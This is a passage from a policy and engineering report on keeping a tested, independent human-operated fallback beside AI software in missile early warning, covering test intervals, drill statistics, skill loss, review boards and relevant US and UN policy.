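A narrower tool that searches past false alarms for similar sensor patterns is more promising. It could suggest innocent causes that an officer can check, such as an exercise in progress, a software change that day or sunlight on cloud. It should also suggest why a silent path might be missing a real attack, so that it doesn't push the conference toward dismissing the warning. It should not be able to lower or delete a warning. Until someone shows that such a tool helps crews in realistic drills, a short printed list of the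 same possible explanations is better.

### Does a second path add confusion?

A second path gives officers more to compare when they have little time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A fallback could add to that information. Additional displays did not prevent confusion in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" even after the command posts had decided that the data were false.

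Conflicting instructions proved fatal in aviation on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns of a collision and tells each crew how to avoid it. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend. Within seconds, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they followed the controller's instruction.

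The accident investigators also found international regulations ambiguous about how pilots should respond to TCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions precedence over the controller's in November 2003.

Pilots can always follow TCAS because it coordinates the two aircraft and a needless climb does little harm. Missile warning should not always favor one path, because the learned software may be better with faint missiles and the simple detector with unfamiliar ones. A command can instead decide in advance which action each combination of alarms permits. An alarm on either path would then open a conference without debate about which path to believe.

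With the illustrative error rates, the two paths would disagree over a false alarm about once every 500 days. A crew could go more than a year without seeing such a disagreement, so its members would have to learn the procedure mainly from drills. Leaders need not watch the comparison, because the supervisor can handle it and send them one short report that names the sources and describes the dispute. With this arrangement, the second path is worth the added work, because without it the officers would have no sign that the first path was wrong.

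## Testing the fallback and keeping it ready

When a fallback runs beside the primary path, the crew notice some of its faults quickly, such as a blank screen. Other faults stay hidden until someone needs the failed part. A battery may no longer hold its charge, a spare voice line may have gone dead, or an officer may have forgotten how to plot a heading. A proof test is a periodic test to find such hidden faults before the fallback is needed.

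### From the workbench to a live shift

Testing should move from the safest methods to the most disruptive, so that most faults turn up where they can do little harm.

Engineers first check each component. They fully discharge the battery, compare the clocks, call on every voice line, and count the numbered blocks that arrive through the data diode. These checks are inexpensive and show which part has failed, but not whether the parts work together. Line checks need their own message format because NORAD's looked like attack warnings in June 1980.

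Next, engineers replay recorded launches through a copy of the fallback and compare its reports with what happened. A computer can process years of launches in a night, including those that were faint or seen against bright cloud. Replays should start from the recorded signal where possible, because a replay that starts from tracks cannot test the detector. No replay can test the antenna or show how the fallback would handle a type of missile that nobody has recorded. Officers who read replays need new ones each time, because people remember striking cases.

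Engineers can then inject faults into a copy that has no connection to live lines. They stop the clock, cut the feed, corrupt a message or make the learned software drop a track, then check whether the monitor detects the fault and the crew choose the right procedure. This is the best test of the switchover triggers, but it covers only faults that somebody has thought of. Few testers would have thought of the flight plan that stopped both of NATS's computers in 2023. Engineers can also use the copy for stress testing, which pushes software to its limits. GAO singled this out as a job for NORAD's off-site facility. One missed update to the copy can make the test results misleading, so engineers should compare its software versions with those of the live system before each session.

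The fourth test is a switchover on the live system. Hayes describes a sensible pattern for this in Strategic Command's 2011 instruction. During scheduled transfers between satellite control sites, both sites kept running and only the "prime" role moved. A crew can similarly move its main report to the fallback and back while both paths keep running. The crew uses only current sensor data, so no test data can escape. The exercise tests whether routing, permissions and labels work on the real equipment, but not how people would react if the primary path failed without notice in the middle of a conference.

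The last test is an unannounced shift with the AI turned off. It is safer to turn it off only for the crew being tested, while a second crew in another room monitors the AI and handles the real warning mission. This is the only test that shows whether the people who happen to be on duty at four in the morning can do the job as fast as the real sensor data arrives, but it cannot show how they would behave under attack.

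Sources differ widely on how many launches such a shift would contain. The Space Force's 2023 figures imply about five real launches a month, or one every 18 eight-hour shifts. Hayes, citing a 2025 video, puts a quiet shift at Buckley at six to 20 missiles. The two sources may count different things, and recent wars may have raised the number. Test planners need to know which figure is closer, because trainers would have to add recorded launches to most shifts at the lower rate, while every shift is already a good test of detection at Hayes's.

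### Keeping test data off live lines

Under the 2011 instruction, operators began practice voice reports with "exercise, exercise, exercise". Data messages need an equivalent label, but a label is not enough. Software can lose or ignore it, and NORAD's alarms of November 1979 and 6 June 1980 both began with tests on equipment that served live users.

Physical separation is more reliable, so the test copy should have no cable to the live lines. During an unannounced shift with added launches, the tested crew's outgoing lines should end at an exercise desk, where staff play the other command posts. The displays that show recorded launches should show nothing else, so that nobody has to guess which missiles are real. Everyone should know an agreed phrase that stops the exercise if a real event occurs.

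Labels can also cause a missed warning if the live software deletes everything marked as a test, because a report of a real launch could carry the wrong label. The live display should show any test-labelled message and alert the supervisor that it has reached a live line. Hayes notes that a regional site could disable its own outgoing links to stop further false reports. A test team should have a similar switch within reach that cuts off only the test equipment.

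### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose that hidden faults occur at random at a constant rate λ, and that a test at every interval τ finds and clears them all. Just after a test, the fallback almost certainly works. The chance that it is broken then climbs to about λτ just before the next test. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a set of MIT lecture slides on nuclear plant reliability, averages that chance over the interval:

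average unavailability ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The approximation works when λτ is small. With one hidden failure every five years, λ is 0.2 a year. Yearly tests then give an average unavailability of 0.2 × 1/2, or 10 per cent, and monthly tests give 0.83 per cent. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand interpret such an average as the share of time the equipment is down. On that reading, the fallback would be broken without anyone knowing for about 37 days a year with yearly tests and three days a year with monthly tests.

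Those figures leave out the time the fallback is out of service for testing. If each test takes it out of service for a time *t*, its total unavailability becomes roughly λτ/2 + t/τ. The table uses the same failure rate and an invented four-hour test.

| Time between tests | Broken without anyone knowing | Out of service for the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 0.05% | 10% |
| One month | 0.83% | 0.55% | 1.4% |
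| One week | 0.19% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| One day | 0.03% | 17% | 17% |

The total is lowest when τ = √(2t/λ), which is about 25 days here. Golay derives a similar result with repair time included. It makes sense to test somewhat more often than the formula suggests, because the crew can arrange cover for a planned outage but not for a fault they don't know about.

Testing can add substantially to the time a system is unavailable. According to NRC's *Item B-61*, an entry in the American nuclear regulator's list of safety issues, studies from 1979 found that testing, maintenance and permitted outages accounted for 30 to 80 per cent of the total unavailability of reactors' emergency cooling systems.

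### Harm that tests do and faults they miss

A test can disturb the system it is supposed to protect. In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC, Kim, Martorell and colleagues used 1985 reports from 30 reactors to examine a quarterly check of the main steam valves. They estimated a 6.7 per cent chance that one check would lead to a reactor shutdown. Counting only that kind of harm, testing the valves more often than every 54 days did more harm than good, yet staff at one plant were testing them every two weeks. For missile warning, the comparable harm is a false alarm that a test sends to other command posts. No public figure exists for how often that happens, but the danger is a good reason to run the frequent tests on the separated copy and fewer tests on the live system.

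The Brookhaven team also warned against more than roughly doubling the interval between tests, because people who rarely run a test are more likely to make mistakes in it.

Golay's slides describe human errors as "typically most important". For example, suppose one test in 100 leaves a switch in the wrong position, and nobody notices until the next test. That mistake alone puts the fallback out of action 1 per cent of the time, however often it is tested. With monthly tests, this is more than the hidden faults contribute. Two simple checks can catch the mistake. Before leaving, the tester sends a known, labelled event through the restored equipment to the exercise desk, and a second person confirms that the live connections are back in place.

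Faults can also go unnoticed in parts that no test covers. Suppose that a tenth of the hidden faults occur in the fallback's antenna and decryption equipment, and every monthly test starts downstream of them. After five years of perfect results, the chance that the fallback has failed is still almost 10 per cent. A yearly check of just those parts would cut the average chance that they have failed to 1 per cent. Testers should therefore list what each test leaves out, and start testing the missing parts before they test the others more often.

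Changing when backups are tested can make them more reliable at no extra cost. Golay compares testing two identical units on the same occasion with testing them half an interval apart. If either unit can do the job and they fail independently, the average chance that both are broken is more than a third lower when the tests are spaced out. A site with two backup receivers should therefore alternate their tests. This also gives staff time to discover a mistake made on one receiver before they repeat it on the other.

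### What 299 clean drills would prove

It is tempting to treat a few successful drills as proof that the fallback works. Suppose that each drill has the same chance *p* of failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95 per cent confidence that *p* is 1 per cent or less, the command needs so many drills that a fallback with a 1 per cent failure chance would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

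0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

That means 299 drills without a failure, or about 25 years of monthly drills. One failure would raise the requirement to 473 drills, or 39 years. A hundred drills would be too few, because a fallback that fails one time in 100 would pass all of them about 37 per cent of the time. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide for quality engineers, also gives 299 and notes that common sense would suggest 100.

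A short record without failures supports only a weak claim about reliability. Twelve successful monthly tests show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure is below 22 per cent, and 60 show that it is below 5 per cent. According to a technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the same run of successes can support many combinations of reliability and confidence. Five successes support a failure chance below 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or below 13 per cent at 50 per cent confidence. A report that gives only the failure chance or only the confidence level is therefore of little use.

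Evidence gathered before the drills can strengthen the conclusions drawn from them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst prediction consistent with what an assessor believed beforehand. Suppose that, after reviewing the design, an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the fallback's chance of failure is at most 1 per cent, and has no firm view about the other 10 per cent. Before any drills, the worst-case estimate of the chance that the fallback fails when next needed is 10.9 per cent. By their method, 12 drills without a failure reduce that estimate to about 1.3 per cent.

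The same 12 drills may not make the assessor any more confident that the failure chance is at most 1 per cent, because the true figure could be just above 1 per cent and 12 drills are too few to reveal such a small difference. The low prediction also depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure, so a reviewer should ask what evidence supports it.

### When the drills are too alike

The 299 figure assumes that the drills are independent, which they are not if they all reuse one easy launch. A fallback that fails on a tenth of real launches but handles the reused one well will pass all 299 drills.

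Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled an assessor who sees a 5 per cent chance that successes tend to come in runs, perhaps because the tests are too easy or the testers fail to notice wrong answers. As successes build up without a failure, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system fails occasionally, so after a long enough perfect record, the likelier explanation is that the tests cannot expose a failure.

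Drills should vary, and some should be hard enough that crews sometimes fail. Test staff should also occasionally insert a wrong answer to check that the scorers catch it.

### What replay and simulation add

Salako and Zhao cite the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, in which a simple hardwired backup had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that reliability at 99 per cent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, which only automated testing can supply. The target for the software-based primary system was ten times looser, and a warning command could also reasonably set a stricter target for its simple fallback than for its primary system.

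Replaying recorded launches can test the fallback's detector many times. If it finds all of 3,000 varied launches, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate falls to about 0.1 per cent, as long as the recordings resemble future launches and engineers did not use them to set the thresholds. That limit does not cover the officer, the telephone line or the supervisor.

Simulation can test the detector on launches that nobody has recorded. Engineers can add an artificial flame to background images with real cloud and glint, then dim the flame until the detector misses half the launches. Knowing the brightness at which detection fails is more useful than a pass rate because it helps a crew judge what an empty plot means. But the result depends on how accurately the engineers model the flame, and a new missile may burn differently.

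When replay and simulation supply the numbers, live drills can concentrate on large faults in the connections between people and equipment. Twelve drills, for example, have a 93 per cent chance of exposing a fault that appears in one drill out of five.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in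 clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

The review seems right to treat the result as an early signal. The study did not assign procedures at random, so a change in season or patient mix could explain part of the fall. But the doctors still regularly worked without AI during the later period, and their results apparently worsened anyway. If the effect is real, a little unaided practice may not be enough, and a yearly manual exercise for warning officers looks inadequate.

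Manual flying is the more familiar comparison, but the aviation research that Stein summarises concerns pilots' vigilance and responses to false alerts, not how fast their skills decline without practice or how much practice restores them. Stein reports that training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them that failures are possible. He also cautions that an organisation using AI can keep up its output while losing the skills it needs to catch the AI's errors, so the problem will not show up in ordinary performance figures.

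Officers who read the plot on every shift before seeing the AI's answer should keep much of their skill, but this does not give them practice at rare tasks, such as plotting a mass attack, working with a failed feed or withdrawing a report by voice. Drills should concentrate on those tasks.

A warning command can measure its officers' skill loss. Officers returning from a month away could read a set of recorded tracks, take a short refresher and then read a second set of equal difficulty. The command could compare their first scores with those from before the break to measure the loss, and use the second set to see how quickly they recover. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 85 per cent correct, it would need about 140 readings from each occasion. At a minute each, these would take less than two and a half hours per occasion, spread over several officers. If most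 of the lost skill returns after one refresher, a short session at the start of a duty period may be enough.

### What to record

The command should record the same measures in every drill and in real use, so that it can compare them over time.

| Record | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first correct assessment | From the first detection on the plot to a report that is right about whether there is a launch and where it is heading | An average hides the slow runs |
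| False calls | Threats reported per 100 harmless tracks | A crew can lower it by reporting less |
| Missed calls | Launches reported as "no launch", per 100 launches, with "cannot tell" counted separately | Easy recordings make it look good |
| Switchover time | From the trigger to the first fallback report that another command post acknowledges | Stopping the clock when the screen changes leaves out the people |
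| Staff currency | Share of posts on each shift held by someone who passed a drill in the past three months | A monthly average hides an unqualified night shift |

Three months is a cautious starting point based on the length of the Polish study, and the command should replace it with a figure from its own measurements. The command should also log "double releases", Strategic Command's term for one missile reported under two track numbers. These could become more common when two paths report the same launch.

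A commander also needs a simple rating that shows whether the fallback is fit to use now. According to Hayes, each part of the regional warning system was rated by the worst of its sensor, processor and communications. Staff also had to report immediately any outage that lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than two minutes, with its cause and the expected time of return. The worst-case rule makes sense because excellent communications cannot make up for a dead sensor. A fallback rating should also include the crew, because otherwise the fallback could be rated fit when nobody on shift can use it.

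The coverage ratings for infrared and radar were less strict. A system was rated green if it covered at least 75 per cent of the area a threat could come from, so up to a quarter could be out of view. A commander should see which part is not covered as well as the colour.

### What outsiders have found

Public audits of warning and command centres deal mostly with buildings, computers and purchasing. In May 1981, GAO's review of NORAD found that Cheyenne Mountain still lacked the better power supply that earlier GAO reports had called for. NORAD's commander had included the money in his budget request for 1982. The mountain's most critical computers had a backup ready to take over from the machine handling live data, but both machines needed electricity. A readiness report should therefore list every unresolved fault and how long it has been open.

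Strategic Command had similar trouble much later. Hayes collects statements by its former commander, General Robert Kehler, about the old headquarters in Nebraska. Two burst water pipes, in December 2010 and January 2011, caused significant outages and displaced staff for several days. The building's computers needed all three of its chillers, which left no spare, and ageing fans caught fire about once a month until 2010. The command moved to a new centre in 2018, and less than a year later the Missouri River flooded much of the surrounding base.

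These accounts show that a fallback can fail because of plumbing, and that people should be able to run it from another building. But neither GAO nor Hayes reports results from a drill in which a crew worked from the backup under time pressure, so an outside reviewer can learn from them whether a spare computer existed but not how well people used it.

### Changes that call for a retest

Test results apply to the equipment and people tested. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model cannot represent software updates, which may remove faults or add new ones. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence about the system after an update.

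| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the learned model | Replay through both paths, then injected faults | The two paths may now miss the same launches, and the switchover triggers suited the old version |
| New or recalibrated sensor | Component checks and replay of that sensor's data | Noise and background differ, so old thresholds may be wrong |
| New network route | Line checks, a cut link on the copy, then live switchover | Two separate routes may now meet at one router |
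| New crew member or supervisor | Recorded readings, then a timed drill in that post | The last crew's results do not transfer |
| New form or checklist | A timed drill on the exercise desk | A small addition can use up the spare seconds |

Someone has to enforce these retests. Hayes describes review boards that controlled changes to the warning system's design and procedures. Such a board could refuse to approve a change for live use until the test results are attached.

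If a change restarts the count of clean drills, frequent updates prevent the fallback from building a useful record. A fallback that is drilled monthly and changed every six months never gets past six clean drills, which only show that its chance of failure is below 39 per cent. The learned software may need regular updates to keep up with new missiles, but the fallback should change as seldom as possible. When a security patch is urgent, engineers can replay the full archive overnight on the separated copy, install the patch on one backup unit and leave the other unchanged until the first has passed a live switchover.

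## Reviewing a fallback against rules, proposals and evidence

A review board can refuse a software update until it has seen test results, but someone has to decide which results to ask for. Public rules on AI and nuclear weapons are little help because most concern the decision to launch, and it is hard to find one that requires a second route to the sensor data or a backup that crews have tested.

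### American law and policy

The main American provision is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, one of the annual laws in which Congress sets Pentagon policy. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress first states its opinion that AI could strengthen the security of early-warning networks, and urges care that AI does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. It then declares a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three concerns: how weapons function, how forces validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

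A false warning could get past all three safeguards. The president could believe the warning and send a genuine order, which crews would carry out by hand with working weapons. Section 1638 mentions early warning only as an area where AI might help, and it includes no test, deadline or office to check compliance. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final say over using nuclear weapons.

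According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards. Section 1535, as Lawfare describes it, creates a committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of AI and write policies that reduce its risks. If those policies cover warning software, they would be a natural place to require a fallback.

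A Senate bill, S. 4113, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The ban would not affect a learned filter that screened out a launch before the crew saw it. The bill also refers to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapon systems, which calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A warning satellite uses no force, so the directive probably does not apply to its software. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the Air Force has designated nuclear command, control and communications as a weapon system, but he mentions this as one of several attempts to organise a fragmented modernisation programme, so it is a weak basis for applying the directive to missile warning.

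The wording that best covers warning comes from military testimony. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. A missile warning clearly informs that decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds almost the same words in a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, though that paper does not mention AI. The State Department also included this wording in the first draft of its declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

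Even this wording does not require an independent path, because an officer who reads a fused AI display is in the loop. Commanders have not always wanted that much human involvement in detection, either. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) reports that in 2020 the head of Northern Command told Congress he preferred people *on* the loop for detecting nuclear missiles, supervising a faster machine.

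### International statements

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls it nonbinding and thinks it remains to be seen whether later administrations will follow through. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements on human control but have not agreed what that control means in practice.

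The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its first operative paragraph, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Hays lists detection, warning and attack characterisation among the five functions of the American system, so on the American definition the demand covers warning data as well as the launch decision. The paragraph does not mention a second path or a tested backup, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

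The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. The United States and Russia both opposed it in the earlier committee vote, which was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against.

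These votes are poor evidence that the governments reject human control. The United Nations account of the final vote records the United Kingdom and the United States voting against the resolution, yet both had promised human control in the 2022 working paper. The resolution's framing may have mattered more. It opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its demand applies until then. A state that intends to keep its nuclear weapons could object to this and still keep people in charge of them.

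### What the proposals request

Policy specialists have gone further than governments, but few of them deal directly with backups.

| Proposal | On redundancy | Related requests |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | Nothing in its five recommendations | Metrics for judging AI proposals; comparison with non-AI alternatives; investment in human skills |
| Hays, 2026 | Resilience and redundancy ahead of speed; one failed component must not bring down the rest | Independent audits, red-team exercises and continuous verification |
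| Hruby and Miller, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021 | Research to define and build "fail-safe" systems | New test methods; open publication where security allows |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2023, as the Federation summarises it | Nothing in its list of possible uses for AI, which includes early warning | None in that list |
| Shanahan, 2025 | No specific backup; people should be able to intervene quickly when AI misbehaves | Studies of AI in neighbouring systems; disclosure of generative AI in nuclear assessments |

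Hays comes closest to asking for an independent fallback. He wants systems that can work in degraded conditions, and he warns that automation could speed up decisions so much that leaders bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report. But his recommendation on redundancy does not specify different software, a route to raw data or a timed drill. A contractor could technically meet it by running two copies of the same program, as Ariane 5 did.

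Hruby and Miller describe the underlying problem more clearly when they write that a person in the loop may find it hard to notice an error in an AI-produced warning, or to reach an independent result in time. They propose AI that people can understand and that engineers test continuously, though they acknowledged in 2021 that neither such systems nor the test protocols existed. "Fail-safe" is also hard to define for a warning system because no output is safe.

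Russia reportedly has a partial precedent, in which an automated warning goes straight to the leadership while the duty operator reports by a separate channel and can argue that the alert is an error. The separate channel protects the operator's dissent from a failure in the automated one, but it would not help if the operator's evidence came from the same software as the alert.

Participants in the Federation's workshop treated early warning as a low-stakes use of AI, apparently with rule-based software in mind. They also agreed that AI output is less worrying when people can check it without time pressure. By that standard, missile warning is one of the riskier uses, because the crew has only minutes to check the output.

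These specialists did not ask for backups, but that doesn't show they oppose them. Most were writing about the whole of nuclear command, which in the United States comprises more than 200 programmes. They also seem to mean different things by "AI". The Federation's participants said it was already in early warning, while seven months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put it directly into its command systems. A rule that applied to "AI" would cause the same confusion, so it should refer to learned components instead.

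A usable requirement could be one sentence long: *No learned component may alter or remove missile-warning data unless the crew on duty can reach the same data without it, and has issued a timed warning that way in the past three months.*

### Breaking the claim into parts

A commander may assure a review board that operators can still issue warnings if the AI fails. That claim is too vague to test because it includes neither a time limit nor the kind of failure. A better claim is that the crew on any shift can send a correct five-answer report within three minutes of a launch, or report that there has been none, even if the learned software stops, fails to show a launch or shows a false one.

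Engineers in safety-critical industries often set out such an argument as an assurance case, which divides a claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The case should state in advance what result would show that a subclaim is false. Otherwise the people who built the system can explain away each bad result.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The data bypass the learned software | Engineers trace the live connections, then make a copy of the software delete a track | The track also disappears from the fallback |
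| The two paths have no unrecorded shared weakness | An inventory, and replays that people have labelled from outside sources | A shared part missing from the inventory, or many launches that both paths miss |
| The fallback can see the launches that matter | Replays that include faint and unfamiliar missiles | It misses a type that the command says it covers |
| The crew notice when the AI is wrong | Faults that testers inject without notice, including a hidden launch | The crew keep relying on the AI after the fallback shows the launch |
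| Every shift has qualified people | Duty rosters set against individual drill records | One shift with no qualified reader |
| The report arrives in time | Times from unannounced night drills, including the slowest | More late reports than the command said it would accept |
| Other command posts use the report | Drills that include the people who receive it | A post deletes it as a duplicate, or waits for the AI to agree |

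All seven subclaims have to be true, so a high average score means little. If a reviewer were 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all seven held would be 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. If the doubts were related, the chance could be from 65 to 95 per cent. The next test should examine the weakest subclaim, because more evidence for the strongest would hardly change the overall chance.

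Each item of evidence also needs a date and a software version, so that the board can tell which subclaims need a retest.

### A station that passes on equipment

A fallback can look ready and still fail, as in this hypothetical station. The station's rule-based detector takes raw detections from the receiving antenna and has its own power, clock and display. It finds 2,991 of 3,000 recorded launches in replays, and monthly equipment tests keep its downtime to 1.4 per cent. An inspector who checked only the equipment would approve it.

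The reviewer then compares three months of rosters with the drill records. Of 273 eight-hour shifts, 41 had no reader who had passed a drill in the previous three months, and 34 of those were night shifts. The backup was therefore usable on about 85 per cent of all shifts, but only 63 per cent of night shifts. The station's monthly report had given a single staffing figure of 85 per cent, with no separate figure for nights.

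The shared data are a worse problem. The reviewer obtains raw detections from 200 other launches, all confirmed by radar or by the country that fired the missile. The learned software misses 10 of them and the fallback misses 12. If the two failed independently, they would have an average of 0.6 misses in common (200 × 0.05 × 0.06), but they have eight.

The engineers tuned and tested the fallback detector on an archive that kept only the tracks the learned filter had passed, which explains the detector's excellent replay score. When the AI misses a launch, the fallback also misses it 80 per cent of the time.

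The reviewer should reject the broad claim and approve the narrower one that the crew can still warn of most launches if the learned software stops while a qualified reader is on duty. The crew probably cannot warn of a launch that the software hides. The station needs more qualified night readers and a detector tuned on unfiltered data, and the reviewer should test the new settings on fresh launches. Until then, the learned filter should mark doubtful tracks without deleting them, and radar sites should report by voice.

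### Who should review it, and what they can publish

The operators know most about how the system behaves in routine operation, so they should collect the evidence. They should not be its only judges, because a bad result reflects on their own command. A military tester from outside that command should choose the night of the unannounced drill, select the recorded launches and keep the answers secret until the crew has finished. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has done comparable work on Patriot and criticized the training, a finding an operator might prefer not to publish.

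GAO's auditors could check that the summaries match the original drill records, that failed drills are counted, and that someone has repaired the faults from the last review. GAO's work on NORAD shows why repeat reviews are useful, since the same power problem appeared in one report after another. Auditors would still depend on the testers for evidence about crews.

The legislature should see the full classified findings, because it can withhold money or order repairs. A committee can also investigate directly. In 1980 Senators Hart and Goldwater published a detailed account of NORAD's false alarms, the last of which had occurred that year. Their report is good evidence that secrecy need not prevent a useful public account.

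Hays identifies proprietary systems and excessive compartmentalisation (limiting each person to one part of a secret programme) as barriers to holding AI accountable. Two reviewers who were each cleared for only one path could both approve the fallback without discovering that the paths used the same clock or training data. At least one reviewer therefore needs access to both paths, including the suppliers' training records. The buyer should write that access into the contract, since a supplier has little reason to grant it later.

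Hays also suggests teams of cleared users who can flag and correct AI output, with a record of each version. A reviewer could replay the cases these users corrected, but would still need to test what they can do without the AI, because they would have seen its answer before correcting it.

The public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker, such as how faint a launch the fallback can detect. It could still include who ran the review, when the last unannounced drill took place, how many subclaims failed, and how many faults had stayed open for more than a year. A command may worry that publishing a failure would tempt an enemy. That worry justifies delaying some details until the repair is finished, but not hiding them from the people who pay for it.

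### Objections to requiring a fallback

**It costs too much.** If each of the backup's 17 or so staff cost $200,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be $3.4 million a year. Ten years of that would equal about 13 per cent of the value of SciTec's $259 million FORGE contract, before any spending on equipment. NATS rejected a similar expense when it decided against hiring 200 people to enter flight plans by hand, but those people would have had to handle most of the normal traffic. The staff of a warning backup have to answer only five questions. The cost objection is stronger for satellites that send down only processed tracks, because a second detector would have to go into orbit.

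Following the Federation's advice to compare AI with simpler alternatives can also save money. If the filter is allowed only to label tracks, not delete them, the crew keeps much of the protection of a second path at almost no cost.

**A second path gives hackers a second target.** Hays warns that adding AI to nuclear command exposes it to new kinds of attack, and another computer adds more ways in. Whether that helps an attacker depends on their aim. If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into each path, independently of the other, the chance of breaking into at least one, which is enough to raise a false alarm, almost doubles to 3.96 per cent. The chance of breaking into both, which is necessary to hide a launch, falls to 0.04 per cent.

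A second warning path is worth the risk it adds only if an alarm on one path cannot trigger anything irreversible. The paths also have to stay separate. If technicians update both from the same laptop, one break-in could hide a launch from both, and the second path would bring little benefit. One-way links and rare updates give attackers fewer ways into the fallback than into the AI.

**There will be more false alarms if either path can open a conference.** At the illustrative rate of one false alarm every 1,000 days, the extra conferences would hardly matter. But a badly tuned detector might raise one serious alarm a week, which would have added two-thirds to the 78 conferences that officers held in 1979 over possible threats to North America. Crews might then begin to dismiss the alarms. The command should therefore set a limit on the fallback's false alarms before testing starts, and the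 reviewer should reject a fallback that exceeds it, even if it never misses a launch.

The hardest objection to answer is that a fallback makes it easier to adopt AI too soon, because officials could point to the backup whenever anyone questioned the learned software. They do face pressure to adopt AI. Even the Senate bill that would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons urges the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively. Shanahan worries that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, and an untested backup could add to that confidence.

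Refusing to build a fallback would not necessarily slow adoption, though. If the Federation's workshop was right that some form of AI is already in early warning, crews may need a backup now. The better safeguard is to make approval of the learned software depend on two separate decisions. First, the software has to pass its own tests and show a benefit that a simpler change could not provide. Reviewers should give it no credit for the fallback in that decision. Then the fallback has to pass too.

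Approval should also lapse if the fallback fails a later review, and the learned software should then stop removing or ranking tracks until the command has fixed the problem. This would give a programme manager who wants to keep the AI in full use a reason to pay for night readers. The rule would be hard to enforce if crews could no longer manage the volume of tracks without the filter, so the command should test whether they can before it first switches the filter on.
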